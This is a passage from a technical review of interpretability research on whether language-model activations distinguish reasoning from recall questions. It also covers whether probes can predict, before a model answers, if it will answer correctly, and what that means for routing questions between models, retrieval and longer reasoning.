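A direction takes little compute to find and is easy to reuse, but it can change when developers train the model further. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained further on GSM8K using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this reinforcement learning method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When Nabi recomputed the direction in the new model, its cosine with the old one averaged 0.45 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and was as low as 0.17. The recomputed direction still separated reasoning questions from recall questions with an AUROC of 1.000.

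Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Their training method, DiRL, computes the direction once at the start and uses it to adjust the rewards in GRPO. A solution whose average activations fall on the reasoning side earns a bonus for differing from other solutions on that side, while one on the memorisation side loses reward for being far from the reasoning-side solutions.

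Xia and colleagues found that after this training the direction had turned by only 5.75 degrees in Qwen3-1.7B and 4.86 degrees in Qwen3-4B, a cosine similarity of about 0.995 between the old and new directions. In the smaller model, the original direction classified questions with 92.6% accuracy before training and 92.4% after it. So Nabi is mistaken in saying that DiRL assumes the direction is stable without testing it.

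Both results may be right for the models tested. Xia and colleagues ran the training themselves, with a very low learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the original model, and they took the direction from the final layer. Nabi doesn't know the training settings behind the public version. Nabi also didn't measure how far unrelated directions had turned, so the change may be part of a general rearrangement of the activations. Either way, anyone who uses such a direction to route questions should check it again after each round of training.

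With DiRL, Qwen3-4B solved 18.3% of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, on a single attempt, against 10.4% with ordinary GRPO. Removing the split between the two sides lowered accuracy. But the split could be useful without separating reasoning from recall. Even after DiRL, only 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to AIME problems fell on the reasoning side. If the split did separate reasoning from recall, the other 60% would have to be mostly memorised, which is hard to believe of a small model's attempts at difficult competition problems. The boundary may be in the wrong place, since Xia and colleagues put it at a projection of zero instead of midway between the two averages.

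### Wording or demand

The direction might represent what a question demands. Or it might represent mathematical content and phrasing, which usually accompany reasoning in these datasets.

Hong and colleagues favour the view that the direction tracks whether a question demands reasoning. They note that the same direction works in English and Chinese, for multiple-choice and open questions, and across subjects as different as physics and history. This shows that the direction doesn't depend on particular English words. But a mathematics problem still has digits and quantities after translation, and under GPT-4o's instructions, numbers raised a question's score in every subject. So if the direction partly tracked numbers, we would expect the same high rank correlations.

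One of the misplaced questions suggests that the direction responded to how the question looked. The question gives the speed *v* of a sound wave of frequency *f* in air and asks for the speed of a wave of frequency 4*f*. The answer is *v*, because the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency. GPT-4o classed this as recall, since someone who knows the fact has nothing to calculate. Llama's activations put it on the reasoning side, apparently because it looks like a calculation, and Llama answered *v*/4.

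One example is weak evidence, and other research has found that activations encode more than a question's vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) used 1,128 educational questions at the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from remembering a fact to creating something new. Probes identified a question's level about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a classifier based on word frequency and 62% for one based on sentence embeddings, which summarise a text's overall meaning. Guessing would give 17%.

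That 17-point lead over word frequencies is much harder to dismiss than the lead in Nabi's experiment, and most of the errors were between neighbouring levels. But the probes also confused questions about applying knowledge with questions about creating something, which are far apart in level but are often both phrased as instructions. The questions came from two collections with different formats, and the probes may have used that difference too.

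Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show that wording alone can activate many features that appear to detect reasoning. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many components, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing reasoning text with other text, much as Hong and colleagues looked for their direction. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of text and inserted a few words or symbols associated with each feature into text without any reasoning. This activated 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The remaining features failed other tests; for example, some paraphrases kept the reasoning but no longer activated the feature.

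These features respond to written reasoning, so the result doesn't directly refute a direction measured on questions, but the same test would work on that direction. "In 1969, 3 astronauts flew on Apollo 11. Which of them stayed in orbit?" has three numbers but needs only recall. "Anna is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carla. Who is the shortest?" has no numbers and needs an inference. If the direction put the first question on the reasoning side and the second on the recall side, it would be separating questions by whether they contain numbers.

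At present, wording and topic can explain most of what Nabi and Hong et al. found. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's results suggest that activations also hold some information about what a question demands, but it is unclear whether this direction captures it.

### Questions that differ only in what they demand

A decisive test would use pairs of questions with the same template and topic, where one needs recall and the other needs reasoning. Units of time are one source of such pairs:

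| Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| How many hours are there in a day? (24) | How many minutes are there in a day? (1,440) |
| How many months are there in a year? (12) | How many hours are there in a year? (8,760) |
| How many years are there in a century? (100) | How many months are there in a century? (1,200) |

None of the questions contains a digit. "Day", "year", "century", "hours" and "months" each appear equally often in both columns. "Years" and "minutes" still indicate which column a question is in, so a full test would need more units or other topics to balance every word. The researchers would compute the direction from ordinary datasets, without training on these pairs, and test whether it separates the columns. If it separated them well, that would support the demand reading. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the direction had reflected topic and wording instead.

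The result is meaningful only if simple rules fail on these questions. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes an early version of a true-or-false logic task in which a solver could get all 800 questions right without deducing anything, by answering "true" whenever the word in the query appeared in the premises.

The researchers would also have to check how the model reaches its answers, since it may have memorised that a day has 1,440 minutes, as people memorise 12 × 12. They could adapt Liu and colleagues' method of changing the numbers and ask how many minutes a 25-hour day would have. A model that still answers 1,440 is probably recalling it.

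A stricter version could remove the influence of wording altogether by changing what the model knows instead of the question:

1. The researchers invent several hundred people, each with a birth year, a wedding year and therefore an age at marriage. Ilse Tarnow, say, was born in 1871 and married in 1899, at 28.
2. They randomly divide the people into two groups and train two copies of a model. The first copy learns the ages of the first group directly, but only the two years for each person in the second group. The second copy learns the reverse.
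3. They ask both copies, "How old was Ilse Tarnow when she married?" One copy can recall 28, while the other has to subtract 1871 from 1899.
4. They keep only questions that both copies answer correctly, so that difficulty doesn't give the answer away, and test whether the activations distinguish recall from subtraction.

Here the same question needs recall in one copy and reasoning in the other, so a classifier that sees only the words can do no better than chance. The pairs about time test whether the model represents a question's type, while the questions about invented people test whether it represents that it will have to recall or reason, given what it has stored. The direction could pass the first test and fail the second, which anyone building a system that routes questions would need to know.

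Nobody seems to have run either version. Xia and colleagues came close to the one that keeps the topic the same on both sides. They had GPT-4o divide the MATH problems into those that need one standard formula and those that need several steps or an unusual idea, and told it to ignore numbers and topic labels. But they mixed these problems with the usual datasets when computing the direction, and even the one-formula problems take some calculation.

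The best example of suitable controls comes from research on written reasoning. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish eight kinds of step in a model's solutions, including recalling a formula, doing arithmetic and making a deduction. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.937 on Qwen3-8B, against 0.849 for a classifier that saw only the words and 0.718 for one that saw only the step's position in the solution. They still scored 0.919 on passages with vocabulary typical of a different kind of step, and 0.917 on passages where between half and three quarters of the tokens were digits or mathematical symbols, although only five kinds of step remained in that last test.

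So activations can distinguish recall from calculation even when the wording is misleading. But Jeong and colleagues measured them while the model was writing the recall or calculation step, so their result doesn't show that a model represents the need for that step before it starts to answer.

### Are recall and reasoning separate inside the model?

If a model used different parts for recall and reasoning, early activity in those parts might show which one it was doing. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They identified layers, attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and neurons that were more active on one kind of task, then disabled them.

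| Parts disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts, same number | −2% | −2% |

Separate processes would produce this pattern, but the experiment was small. With 30 prompts of each kind, a loss of 15% is at most four or five questions. The division by depth is also doubtful. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers support recall and deeper ones support reasoning, but in their cross-validation only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently favoured reasoning, and layers as deep as 25 favoured recall.

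Some of the prompts were close to matched pairs because both prompts in a pair used the same facts. For example, one prompt asked for the capital of France, while the other stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. But the templates differ, and the second prompt contains its own answer, so a model could answer correctly by picking out the only continent mentioned, without combining the two facts.

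Differences in format could also explain the selective damage. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that small sets of weights can matter for a fact in one kind of task, such as answering an open question, but hardly matter for the same fact in another, such as checking whether a statement is true. Disabling parts of a model can therefore harm one task and spare another, even when both depend on the same stored fact.

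Wang and colleagues compared many more questions, from 24 benchmarks, without disabling anything. In the lowest four layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they measured the share of activations close to zero at the last token of each prompt. They found no significant difference between benchmarks that mainly need knowledge and those that mainly need reasoning (*p* = 0.19). When they added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the ranking of the benchmarks on this measure had a correlation of only 0.37 with the original ranking. Comparisons at the last token, including those by Hong and colleagues and by Nabi, can therefore depend on how a prompt ends. Nabi reduced this risk by putting all 400 questions into the same template.

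Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference when they trained probes to identify the correct option in multiple-choice questions before the model answered. They compared each probe with a baseline that always picks the most common correct letter. In Qwen, the best probe beat this baseline by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, by 22 on biomedical questions, by 18 on logic problems and by 11 on mathematics. In Llama and OLMo, the probes barely beat the baseline on logic and mathematics. When they swapped the prompt templates for the two kinds of question, the probes still beat the baseline by more on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions, averaged over the three models.

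A model may therefore have much of the answer to a knowledge question before it writes anything, but this is less often true for a reasoning question. Difficulty could explain some of this gap, because a probe can't find a correct answer that the model can't reach without writing out steps. For routing, whether the answer is already present may be a more useful sign than the type of question. Some researchers have looked for this sign through a separate direction that tracks whether the model will be correct.

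## Predicting from the question alone whether a fact is known

Before a model writes anything, its weights either contain a fact, such as a minor politician's birth year, or they don't. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate the probability that they had the answer to a question, without first proposing one. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know".

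### Training a model to estimate what it knows

Kadavath and colleagues asked a model each TriviaQA question 30 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, they added the question to the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then gave the model a small extra output, which turns the activations at the question's last token into a probability that the model knows the answer, and trained it together with the rest of the model. Unlike training a probe, this changes the model's own weights, so a good result shows that a model can learn to predict its success, but not how well it could do so before the training.

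The share of correct answers is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks a number at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans.

Their largest model had 52 billion parameters. On new trivia questions, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.864 and were well calibrated. They then tested the same model on other tasks and compared it with a version also trained on every task in the table except GSM8K.

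| AUROC of P(IK) on new questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Trivia training transferred best to arithmetic. The arithmetic problems ranged from 36 plus 32 to 7,781 minus 5,071, so an estimate that fell as the numbers got longer would have ranked them well. This makes the transfer less surprising, even if arithmetic requires reasoning.

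The probabilities themselves transferred badly and were mostly too low. On arithmetic, the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where always forecasting 50% gives 0.25) was 0.194 after trivia training and 0.042 after training on all four tasks. A system that declined every question with a forecast below 50% would probably have declined many sums the model could do, even though the ranking was excellent.

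Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) might just measure how hard a question is for any model. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design on different text, then compared their estimates on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average estimate was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. General difficulty can't produce this pattern, because it would push both models' estimates in the same direction. Still, the gaps are only 5 to 7 points, and some of that could come from each model being stronger in certain subjects, rather than from information about which individual facts it has stored.

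They also trained each model to predict the other's success. Model B predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.872, and model A predicted B's with 0.846. The two models predicted A's success equally well. So a model with different training had most of the information needed for the estimate.

### A direction for correct answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a similar signal in six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, without any further training of the models. They used the same subtraction of averages as Hong and colleagues, but grouped the questions by whether the model went on to answer them correctly:

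**w** = **μ**(right) − **μ**(wrong)

score(**h**) = (**h** − **μ**) · **w** / |**w**|

Here **h** is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, **μ**(right) and **μ**(wrong) are the averages for the two groups, **μ** is the midpoint between them and |**w**| is the length of **w**. A positive score means the question lies on the same side as the questions the model got right. The same question can be in different groups for different models.

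They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model and other TriviaQA questions to compute the direction, then tested it on five more datasets. Three were factual and came from public tables: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The other two were simple arithmetic and GSM8K. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

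One baseline was the confidence each model stated when asked how likely it was to answer correctly. The other was a classifier trained on TriviaQA to predict which questions the model got right, using only a numerical summary of the question's text produced by a separate OpenAI model.

| AUROC | Direction, Llama 3.3 70B | Stated confidence, Llama 3.3 70B | Question text only, Llama 3.3 70B | Direction, range over six models |
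|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.734–0.826 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.680–0.825 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.732–0.880 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 | 0.586–0.770 |
| Arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.782–0.858 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.499–0.601 |

On TriviaQA, the simple text classifier in the table predicted better than the direction for five of the six models, and a more flexible text classifier, built from decision trees, did so for all six. Anyone who tested only on trivia would conclude that looking inside the model doesn't improve prediction.

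The direction did better on new kinds of factual questions. It beat both comparisons for every model on cities (by 7 to 22 points of AUROC) and birth years (by 6 to 12), and for five of the six models on medals. This is the study's best evidence that the direction depends on what each model has stored, since patterns in the wording of trivia questions help little with a list of cities.

Stated confidence was a weak predictor almost everywhere. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was no better than guessing on all four factual datasets. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the direction led the best alternative on arithmetic by 28 to 39 points, but their results for Llama 3.3 70B contradict this.

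A much simpler internal signal can also predict about as well as a probe. Seo and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to answer in one word, then measured its confidence by the highest probabilities it gave to candidates for its first token. On ParaRel, with no subject shared between training and test, this measure had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the probe. Without the one-word instruction, its AUROC was only 0.60, perhaps because the first token of a longer reply is often an opening word that has little to do with the fact.

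Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Those questions had the lowest scores along the direction, below questions the models answered incorrectly. Training had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which would explain why the scores were low but not why they were lower than for other wrong answers. It therefore seems reasonable to read the direction as a measure of confidence.

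### Sums that behave like facts

The direction came from trivia questions, but it predicted success at arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 and was close to useless on word problems. If arithmetic were reasoning in the same sense as word problems, the direction should have failed on both.

The arithmetic questions include "What is 5 plus 2?", which a model can recall as easily as a capital city. But the example questions in the prompt also include 927 plus 855 and 531 times 955, and models are very unlikely to have memorised that product. The models had to give each result directly. They presumably got most of the small sums right and many of the long products wrong. A score that reflected how readily a model could produce an answer would separate the small sums from the long products, just as it separates famous people from obscure ones.

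Research on how a model adds suggests that an answer can be both recalled and calculated. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model, then checked their results by intervening in the real one. To add 36 and 59, the model uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to get the last digit (6 and 9 give a number ending in 5). In parallel, it estimates that the total is near 92, and it combines the two results to get 95.

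The same table entry is active when the model predicts the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from about 1960, so the model can get 1995 by adding the volume number to a founding date. A question about that year would seem to need only recall, though the model calculates the answer.

The transfer from trivia to arithmetic is consistent with this picture and with the finding by Merullo and colleagues that removing memorised material damages both factual answers and arithmetic. It doesn't show which sums a model recalls, because the direction could simply give lower scores to multiplication and to long numbers. The text classifier's failure on arithmetic doesn't rule this out, because it was trained on trivia, which would have included few sums. A fairer baseline would predict success from the number of digits and the operation. If it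 did this as well as the direction does, the transfer would be no evidence about recall. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't report such a test.

Their near-chance AUROC on GSM8K mostly applies to word problems that a model tries to solve without writing out its reasoning. The examples in the prompt went straight from the problem to a final number, and the models got only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems right. Kadavath and colleagues let their model write out its reasoning on GSM8K, and its estimate, trained on trivia questions, reached an AUROC of 0.624, which is better but still poor.

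The activations do contain some information about success on word problems. A classifier using a direction learned from GSM8K was 65 to 67% accurate, compared with 50% using the trivia direction, and supervised probes for mathematics can do better still. In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 of 80 gave the best results on trivia questions, but layer 32 was best for the mathematical datasets, with an AUROC of 0.979 on arithmetic and 0.625 on GSM8K. Choosing the layer by its test results inflates these figures, but part of the failure on word problems probably came from using the wrong layer.

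### When the wording gives difficulty away

The difficulty of a reasoning question is often visible in its text, because problems with more premises or steps are usually harder for any model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from a set of premises. Before the models answered, a baseline of four simple measures, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success on unfamiliar data better than every probe on the activations.

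A model's success is harder to predict from the question alone when the question is factual. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared predictors of success for Qwen 3.5 4B on BBH, a collection of general reasoning tasks, and MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams.

| AUROC | BBH (reasoning) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the question | 0.74 | 0.53 |
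| Probe before the answer | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Alkiek and colleagues conclude that difficulty on BBH can be detected from the question, while difficulty on medical questions depends on whether the model knows the fact. This distinction may be too simple, since clinical exam questions often take some inference as well as knowledge. Still, the medical result is a reason to doubt how well success can be predicted before answering in general. The model had been trained specifically to make its success predictable, yet the probe used before the answer scored only 0.63. When they tuned a system to decide when this model should reason at length, the best setting ignored that early probe and always wrote a quick answer first, then used the probe on that answer.

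Medical exam questions also differ from lists of cities and people because they are full of common terms that appear thousands of times in a model's training data. If a probe depends partly on how familiar the subject of a question is, that signal will be of little use on these questions.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found parts of a model that respond to whether a name is familiar. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small open models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

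They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations at the last token of each name into features. They scored each feature by taking the share of known names that activated it and subtracting the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that weren't specific to basketball or cinema, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose the top one. They reversed the subtraction to find a feature for unknown names in the same way.

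The resulting features are sensitive to small changes in a name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

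To test whether these features affect behaviour, they changed them in the version of Gemma 2 2B trained for conversation and asked it 100 questions about unknown names:

- Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.
- Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. Asked about an invented player called Wilson Brown, the model normally declined, but with this change it made up an answer.
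- Altering the weights so that the model could no longer represent the unknown-name feature made it decline far less often.

The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The pushes were also about twice the size of the model's normal activations. Ferrando and colleagues compared them with equally strong pushes along random features, so size alone is unlikely to explain the results. But pushes that large don't show how much the feature matters in ordinary use.

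The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. In these models, attention heads in the later layers move facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend less to unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature on a known name, the heads attended less to that name too.

A model may recognise a name but still answer the question wrongly, so the researchers ran a separate search for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.732, measured before the answer and only on questions the model attempted. This feature also responds to news reports in which a cause is still under investigation or a patient's condition is undisclosed. The model may therefore be reusing a general representation of missing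 information.

### How a familiar name leads to a confident error

Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that connects recognition to the decision to answer. In a conversation, one group of features is active by default and leads the model to reply that it can't answer. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of him. It answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan because the known-name features suppress the default group. When the researchers activated those features for the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport.

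This arrangement works as long as the model knows the answer whenever it recognises the name. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. These features suppressed the default refusal, and the model then produced the most plausible paper it could. When the researchers reduced the features' activity enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous co-author of the study.

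The explanation is convincing for this example, but it is unclear how widely it applies. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the account is missing other parts of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes.

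The Karpathy error resembles the mistake that Reder and Ritter's participants made with familiar numbers. The direction for correct answers may have the same weakness. Among the questions Mistral 7B got wrong, one of the highest scores was for the birth year of A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*. The model answered 1892 instead of 1882. The highest scores among correct answers were for questions about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

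The datasets make it hard to tell whether the direction measures anything beyond fame. The birth-year questions differ only in the person's name and a short description, and the city questions differ only in the city. If models answer correctly about famous people and wrongly about obscure ones, a score for fame alone will rank the birth-year questions well. Such a score should help less with the medal questions, because a model may have learned about gymnastics, the team event and the 1948 Olympics without learning who won. For five of the six models, the direction did worse on medals than on any other factual dataset. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute this to the questions being harder, but we would also expect it if the direction mostly tracked familiarity.

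Asking many questions about each person would help separate the two explanations. The test would include only people about whom the model gets some facts right and others wrong, and would check whether the score distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones within each person. A person's fame is the same for every question about them, so a score based on fame alone would have an AUROC near 0.5. Ferrando and colleagues' data can't be used for this test, because they labelled whole names as known or unknown and left out the names in between.

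### What a low score means for routing

Even if these scores were perfectly accurate, a low one would only show that the model is unlikely to answer correctly, not whether it should look up a fact or work out the answer. For example, a router that sent every low-scoring question to a search engine would look up 531 times 955, which should be calculated instead.

Kadavath and colleagues' experiments show that the estimate responds to both factual information and reasoning hints. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, their model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the estimate rose to 78%. On GSM8K problems, it rose as the researchers revealed more of a worked solution, and it fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. Incorrect solutions also raised it, but less than correct ones. These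 changes appear only after someone supplies the article or hint, and the original 18% doesn't indicate which of the two would help.

A router would therefore also need the question type. It could use the trivia direction for recall questions, but it would need a separate predictor for reasoning questions, because on GSM8K the trivia direction hardly separates the problems a model will solve from those it won't.

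## Predicting success at mathematics and code before the reasoning starts

A direction learned from trivia hardly works on GSM8K. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems, then used the probes to choose a model and an amount of reasoning for each problem.

### Several meanings of success

A model can solve a long problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so Lugoloobi and colleagues used more than one label. One was the success rate, the share of repeated attempts that are correct. They ran small Qwen models 50 times on each problem and ran GPT-OSS-20B five times. GPT-OSS-20B is an open reasoning model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings.

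The other labels are yes or no, and depend on a fixed rule for producing the final answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which gives a single answer. Majority voting takes the most common of five answers. If a model gives the right answer twice and three different wrong answers, its success rate is 0.4, but majority voting still picks the right answer. For programming, a problem counts as solved if any of five programs works.

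The probes were linear and read the model's activations at the last few tokens of the prompt. These tokens are fixed markers that end the user's message and open the model's turn, so any difference in activations between two problems must come from the text before them. Lugoloobi and colleagues chose the layer and token on validation problems and tested the chosen probe once on others. A reasoning model asked for its confidence may solve the problem first, and reading activations avoids this.

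They compared the probes with two surface baselines, the number of words in the prompt and the frequency of each word. They also trained a small neural network on the same activations, in case these contained the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

About 4,000 of the problems came from the AMC, a series of American school competitions, and had difficulty ratings estimated from students' results. These ratings allowed a direct comparison between what is hard for people and what is hard for a model.

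| Rank correlation on AMC problems | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

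A model's activations predict which problems students find hard better than which ones the model itself finds hard. Part of the reason is that a problem's wording indicates much of its difficulty for people. Label quality probably matters too. The human ratings draw on large numbers of students, while GPT-OSS had only five attempts per problem. A problem that it solves 90% of the time will get a perfect score in 59% of such samples, and one that it solves 98% of the time will get a perfect score in 90% of them, so the two often tie. Better models produce more ties, and no probe can rank tied problems. But the score for the Qwen models was still only 0.64 with 50 attempts per problem, so noisy labels can't be the whole explanation.

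The probes detected something besides general difficulty. At every reasoning level, a probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its majority-vote failures better than human difficulty ratings did. But the length of the model's reasoning followed the human ratings, increasing on problems that students found hard, even those it could reliably solve. A router that assigned long reasoning to problems people find hard would therefore waste much of it.

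### More reasoning and less foresight

Between low and high reasoning, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC for majority-vote success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes success harder to read off in advance. But the accuracies are for MATH alone, and the AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME. The separate results, with the AMC added, look less uniform:

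| AUROC of the linear probe | Test problems | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

AIME accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the average. At high reasoning, the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC depends entirely on where the probe ranked the two failures. An AUROC of 0.375 means that the probe ranked the solved problem higher in 21 of the 56 possible pairs of one solved and one failed problem. Two failures are far too few to support a conclusion. The AMC is much better evidence because the model still failed nearly 500 of those problems at high reasoning. The probe clearly got worse at identifying those failures.

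On MATH, the probe didn't get worse, which may be due to grading. At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS solved 92.0% of MATH problems but 93.3% of the 2025 AIME and 96.3% of older AIME problems, which are generally much harder. AIME answers are always whole numbers, while MATH answers include fractions, intervals and formulas that an automatic grader can fail to match. If many of the recorded MATH failures are grading errors of this kind, a probe could predict them from the form of the expected answer, however well the model reasons.

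### Why a derivation should be harder to foresee than a lookup

When a model recalls a fact, the activations at the last token of the question may already contain the answer, but in a long derivation most of the work comes after that token. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will then succeed 67% of the time. A forecaster who knew this probability exactly still couldn't tell whether the next attempt would contain an error. If every problem in a test had the same 67% chance of success, the forecaster would give them all the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5.

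Real models correct some of their mistakes, so the arithmetic is only approximate. But there is good evidence for the premise. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that interrupted Qwen2.5 models after each step of their GSM8K solutions and immediately asked for the answer. It concludes that the models do compute towards the answer as they write.

More reasoning should also change the mix of failures. A model with a long budget solves many of the problems that visibly need a lot of work and that it would fail on with a short budget, so accidental errors make up a larger share of its remaining failures.

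In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models and restarted the models from many points along each one. For more than half of the wrong solutions, the models reached the right answer at most a tenth of the time from every starting point, including the bare problem. Those failures could in principle be predicted before the reasoning starts. The other failures were not settled at the start. Some solutions stayed recoverable to the end, and some became unrecoverable at one particular step, typically 70 to 75% of the way through. The derivation argument therefore explains a large minority of failures on hard problems.

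A falling AUROC is therefore ambiguous. The probe may have got worse at reading the activations, or the activations may contain less information to read. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes judging a probe against a floor, set by what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, the best score any predictor could achieve. In one of its tests, on small models trained to combine the results of several studies, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe still achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement over the floor. For GPT-OSS, the floor set by the word-frequency baseline also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58. One could estimate the ceiling by running each problem many times and checking how well half of the attempts predict the other half, but five attempts are too few for that.

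The non-linear probe's results are a weak reason to give up the idea that long derivations are harder to foresee. Its average AUROC was 0.76 at high reasoning, close to its 0.79 at low reasoning, which could mean that the information was still there but a linear probe could no longer read it. But its advantage over the linear probe comes from AIME, where the score rose from 0.375 with the linear probe to 0.858 with the non-linear one, and both scores depend on the same two failures. On MATH and GSM8K, the non-linear probe did worse than the linear one (0.823 against 0.855, and 0.610 against 0.680). It also did worse at predicting success rates on the AMC at high reasoning, with a correlation of only 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe.

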